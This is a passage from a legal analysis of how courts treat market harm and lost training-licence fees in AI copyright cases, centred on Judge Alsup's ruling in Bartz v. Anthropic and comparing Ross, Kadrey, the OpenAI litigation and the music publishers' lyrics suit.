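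The Authors Guild and the Copyright Alliance do not really answer Alsup. Evidence of licensing deals, like the word "potential" in the statute, helps to show that a market exists or may exist soon, but Alsup accepted that point. More deals would not change his ruling, because he held that the law does not entitle authors to this market. Critics need to challenge the finding that training is transformative, or argue that lost fees should count even when a use is transformative.

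The U.S. Copyright Office came closer to the second argument in its May 2025 report on AI training, which took roughly the *Texaco* approach. It said that the fourth factor will weigh against unlicensed training where licences are available to meet developers' needs, but may favour fair use where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, because there is then no functioning market to harm.

The Office's approach has the advantage of taking account of real payments, but it makes fair use depend on the date and the industry. Anthropic downloaded its first pirated books in 2021, and the earliest deal on the Copyright Alliance's list dates from July 2023. Under this approach, training on a novel could be easier to defend in 2021 than the same training in 2026. Developers might also hesitate to sign licences if doing so would strengthen the case against everyone who trains without one.

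Chhabria agreed with Alsup about lost licence fees, though he disagreed with him about competition from AI-written books. He called the licence-fee argument a "clear loser" and held that the authors suing Meta were "not entitled" to the market for training licences. He would not count fees lost through a transformative use, because counting them would make the fourth factor favour the copyright owner in every case.

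But Chhabria also expected most developers to end up paying, because he thought training would often be unfair: it floods the market with competing works, and developers would then need licences. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that this would stop the technology, given the billions that companies expect to earn. So an author cannot use lost fees to prove that training is unfair, but she may be able to collect fees once she has proved it some other way. This seems to be the cleanest answer to the circularity problem, and it accepts that training licences have value.

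### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

One line of AI decisions does recognise a market for training data. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts that Ross asked for a licence to train on Westlaw content and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought training material from another company, whose writers had drawn on headnotes, the short summaries of the legal points in a judicial opinion that Westlaw's editors write.

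In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in a Delaware trial court, said a jury should decide whether Ross had harmed a market. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. *AI training, copyright infringement and fair use* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces a passage in which he identified two markets, an existing one for legal-research platforms and a potential one for "data to train legal AIs", which he called "obvious". He thought it made no difference whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools, because "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough".

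That sentence is hard to reconcile with Alsup's ruling. Bibas also skips the circularity problem there, since he did not first establish that Thomson Reuters was entitled to the market. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Bibas for treating the fourth factor as supreme. But he conceded that the finding on market harm "may not be entirely unreasonable" in this case, because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

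Alsup distinguished *Ross* because it did not involve generative AI. This difference helps explain why he found Anthropic's use more transformative, but it doesn't by itself explain why lost fees for training data would count as market harm in *Ross* and not in *Bartz*. He did not discuss *Ross* in his analysis of market harm.

The appeal went to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. At the hearing in June 2026, Thomson Reuters cited Ross's payment to another supplier as evidence of a market for training data, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross answered that there could be no market because nobody else had used headnotes to train AI. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, claiming that a licensing market for training data was already established.

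On 29 September 2026 the court affirmed Bibas's decision. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In her summary of the holding, she relies on the fact that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, and she doesn't mention licence fees.

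The court seems to have based its finding of market harm on lost fees for training licences as well as on the rival product. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes it as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". He says the judges noted that Thomson Reuters itself used the headnotes as training data, and did not think the absence of licences to others disproved a market. Mills is not an ideal source, since he also appears to say that the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling in *Bartz*, a case it never heard.

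Even if his quotations are accurate, his headline overstates the ruling. The court weighed the licensing market together with a product built to replace Westlaw and a use it called "minimally transformative at best", a phrase that TechSpot quoted in its 2026 article on the decision. It did not hold that a licensing market alone is enough to defeat fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

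The two rulings are therefore consistent if lost fees count as market harm when a use is barely transformative but not when it is highly transformative. However, if the Third Circuit counted a lost training fee in *Ross*, Alsup's exclusion of such fees cannot be defended solely on the ground that the copying was private, because Ross's customers saw passages from judicial opinions and never saw a headnote. His ruling has to rest on how different Claude's purpose is from that of the books.

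## What the ruling rests on and how far it reaches

Alsup applied the fourth factor separately to Anthropic's pirated library copies, scanned library copies and training copies, and reached a different result for each. Johnson's *The Feather Thief* is a useful example for following his reasoning, because Anthropic both pirated and bought it.

### One book, three results

Anthropic kept four pirated copies of Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, from three collections it downloaded in 2021 and 2022. It later bought the book in print and had it scanned. Alsup wrote in his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that at least one book by each author went through every stage of training. He did not say which books, so it is only an assumption here that Johnson's was *The Feather Thief*.

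Alsup held that the pirated copies displaced demand "copy for copy". This is the ordinary kind of loss under the fourth factor, because Johnson sells books and Anthropic took his without paying. Anthropic argued that it could have borrowed books from a library or bought them second-hand without owing the authors anything. Alsup replied that it had done neither. "Copy for copy" still slightly overstates Johnson's loss, since a company stocking one library would be unlikely to have bought four copies of the same book.

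For the scanned copy, Alsup also assumed that Johnson had suffered a loss, because Anthropic would have bought new digital copies from the authors if it had been unable to buy used print ones. He did not count this loss, because he thought copyright gives an author no right to charge again for a change of format. He relied on *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), where the Supreme Court found no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The authors also feared that the digital files might leak. Alsup found no sign that Anthropic meant to share its files or could not secure them, and said that authors could sue separately over any that leaked.

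| Copies of *The Feather Thief* | Johnson's assumed or proven loss | Did it count? | Fourth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated library copies | Sales of the book | Yes | Against fair use |
| Scanned library copy | Sale of a digital edition | No | Neutral |
| Training copies | Sales lost to AI-written books; training-licence fees | No | For fair use |

Alsup considered whether the law gave Johnson the exclusive right to what he had lost the chance to sell. The size of the loss had little to do with these results. Alsup counted only the lost book sale, even though an author's $2,500 share of a training licence on HarperCollins's terms is worth far more than the royalty on one book.

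Alsup called the fourth factor neutral for scanning and favourable for training, but he did not explain the difference. The reason is hard to see, because in both cases he assumed a real loss and then excluded it. He may have thought that training copies replace no edition of the book at all. The difference probably did not affect the outcome, since he found the scanning fair with a neutral fourth factor and thought the case for training was at least as strong on the first factor.

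### What if every developer did the same?

Alsup answered Anthropic's point about the single forgone book sale by reasoning that, if courts condoned the conduct as fair use, anyone could steal a book that was for sale as long as they vaguely intended to do something transformative with it later. He quoted Anthropic's lawyer, who had said at the hearing that taking any textbook for research "would destroy the academic publishing market".

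Alsup did not ask this question about training. If he had, both of the authors' losses would have looked larger. If every developer could train on any book it had lawfully acquired, Johnson would never collect a licence fee from any of them, and he would face competition from the users of every model instead of only Claude's. In return, he would sell each developer one copy of *The Feather Thief*, or none if it bought the book second-hand.

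Asking about widespread conduct probably would not have changed Alsup's answer. The question helps a judge measure harm, but Alsup had already assumed that both losses were real and excluded them because of their kind. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI, explicitly defends that approach. It accepts that widespread conduct can be relevant, but only if the competition arises from the particular use and involves "the requisite substitutive similarity".

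Alsup still should have addressed the point. When he discussed piracy, only a page after training, he described the question as something "the test requires". It would also matter a great deal to a judge who rejected his exclusions. One developer's effect on one author is usually slight, so Chhabria's theory of market dilution depends on assuming that other developers will do the same.

### The claim the authors did not make

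The authors conceded that Claude had never given users an infringing copy of their books. Alsup wrote that if it had, they "would have a different case", and that they could bring that case if Claude ever did so.

He relied on the concession for three of the four factors. Under the first, he compared Claude's filters with the limits Google placed on how much of a book its search tool would show. Under the third, he thought copying entire books was "especially reasonable" because none of the text reached the public. Under the fourth, the concession meant that no reader could have used Claude's output as a copy of *The Feather Thief*.

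The concession matters more because, on Alsup's assumption that the models had memorised the books, only the filtering software kept Claude from giving users Johnson's text. A developer that lets anyone download its model, as Meta did with Llama, cannot rely on such a filter and would need evidence that the model itself reproduces very little. Meta had that evidence in *Kadrey*.

Alsup did not say how the different case would be decided. Infringing output might give an author a separate claim about that output and leave the training fair, or it might show that the training was unfair because the copies made for it ended up replacing the book. Alsup insisted on judging each use separately, which supports the first reading. But he also raised the concession at the start of his discussion of the harm done by the training copies, which suggests that he thought output was relevant to whether training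 was fair.

### Did he rule too early?

The Copyright Alliance complained in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that Alsup ruled "well before discovery in the case was complete", which it called highly unusual. Discovery is when each side must hand over evidence. The Alliance suggested that with more discovery, Alsup might have recognised that a licensing market exists.

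Anthropic had asked for the early ruling in place of a planned motion to dismiss the suit. The ruling was the first substantive order in the case, though it followed full briefing, a hearing and a further round of briefs.

Alsup agreed that the record had gaps and blamed Anthropic for them. The company had declined to say what copies it made for purposes other than training its commercially released models, and said it could not count all the copies it had made even for those models. Alsup refused to excuse any copies that engineers had made from the library for other purposes, because the record on them was "too poorly developed".

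On licensing, the Alliance's objection has little force, because Alsup had already assumed that a market could develop. The objection is stronger on Claude's output. With more time, the authors might have tested Claude, found passages from their books, and amended their complaint. No one can know whether they would have found any, but that evidence could have mattered even on Alsup's own reasoning.

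### A trial judge's decision, and a settlement

Alsup's ruling is a federal trial judge's decision, so it binds no other judge, even in his own district. Other courts may follow it if they find it persuasive, but Judge Chhabria disagreed with part of it two days later. The Alliance expected an appeals court to correct it.

That will not happen in this case, because the parties settled. Alsup had ordered a trial on the pirated library copies, and the Copyright Act allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The maximum for the roughly 482,000 books the settlement eventually covered would have exceeded $72 billion. So Anthropic had good reason to settle even though it had won on training.

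Alsup gave preliminary approval to the $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025 and later retired. His colleague Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the largest known settlement of a US copyright case and says she rejected arguments that it was too small. The settlement comes to about $3,000 per book, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), and authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books.

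The agreement released claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including for training. It did not release claims about infringing output or give Anthropic a licence for the future. The $3,000 is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because Anthropic paid it to avoid a trial over piracy after the judge had held that the training was lawful.

By settling, both sides gave up the chance to have the Ninth Circuit review the fair-use ruling. Anyone appealing the settlement would be disputing its terms, so the court would not have to decide whether training is fair use. Alsup's reasoning on market harm therefore stands, but no higher court has endorsed it.

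### The OpenAI litigation

The largest test is now in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a group of suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the filmmaker Ken Burns joined briefs for the plaintiffs, while library associations and the writer Kevin Kelly supported the defendants. The news publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

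Two differences from *Bartz* make Alsup's ruling harder to apply. *The New York Times* alleges that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles, so the defendants do not have the concession that helped Anthropic. Stein is also bound by the Second Circuit's decisions in *Texaco* and *TVEyes*, which Alsup could distinguish briefly because they came from another circuit. *Bill Graham Archives* binds Stein too, and it gives OpenAI a good argument against counting lost licence fees as market harm if he finds training transformative enough.

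The Justice Department's filing supports OpenAI and quotes Alsup's description of training as "transformative—spectacularly so". The department argues that the fourth factor counts only "significant substitutive competition", which requires the public to receive a substantial part of the author's own expression. Training by itself doesn't give the public any of that expression. The department says that if a model later produces an article that isn't substantially similar to one in the *Times*, copyright doesn't protect against any lost sale.

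The department goes further than Alsup did. He said that infringing output would make a different case, but the department says that the possibility of harmful output is "simply not relevant" to whether training is fair. Under its view, an author could sue over a particular output, but that output would not help her case against training.

The department doesn't apply this separation consistently. It also argues that the fourth factor should consider public benefits, and lists the stories, songs and film scripts that people can write with language models. Those benefits come from a model's output just as much as the lost sales do. If Stein may consider what people gain from using a trained model, it seems odd to forbid him from considering what authors lose. Alsup avoided this problem because he did not weigh public benefits under the fourth factor.

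The filing's discussion of the fourth factor also doesn't address lost training fees as a form of market harm, or mention *Texaco* or *TVEyes*. The department warns that mandatory fees would favour the richest technology companies and "legacy media outlets", and takes no position on whether licensing is feasible. Stein will therefore get little help from the filing on the issue where New York precedent is most awkward for OpenAI. He doesn't have to defer to the government's view anyway, because the government is not a party.

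Some outsiders would set the limits of fair use differently. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use. But Rijo reports that the foundation thought fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably was not.

### Song lyrics

*Concord v. Anthropic* is closer to the case that Alsup set aside. Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued in 2023, and the case is before Judge Eumi Lee in Alsup's district. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that they asked her to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's output.

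Anthropic cites both Alsup and Chhabria in reply, and denies that the publishers have any right to a market for training licences. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), it also argues that whoever prompts Claude for lyrics is the direct infringer, that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples, and that it has strengthened its guardrails. Anthropic also quotes Universal telling investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". Anthropic would need that quote only if Lee rejected Alsup's view that such competition doesn't count.

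The guardrails could be important because Alsup relied on filters that, on his record, let nothing infringing through. If Lee finds that Claude gave ordinary users the words of a song, she can accept all of Alsup's reasoning about competition and still find legally relevant harm. Lyrics are short, and a reader who gets a complete lyric from Claude has little reason to look for it elsewhere. If only the publishers' agents obtained the lyrics, the evidence of lost customers would be much weaker.

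Lee has given mixed signals. At a hearing on 21 October 2026 she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her difficulty is understandable because a verbatim lyric, a mash-up and a new song in a familiar style raise different questions about substitution.

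On 4 November a California federal judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to try again. That decision, which Law360 covers in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, seems to belong to a second suit. As of early December 2026, neither Lee nor Stein appears to have ruled on fair use. An appeal from Lee's eventual decision would go to the Ninth Circuit, which could adopt or reject Alsup's reasoning for every federal trial court in California.
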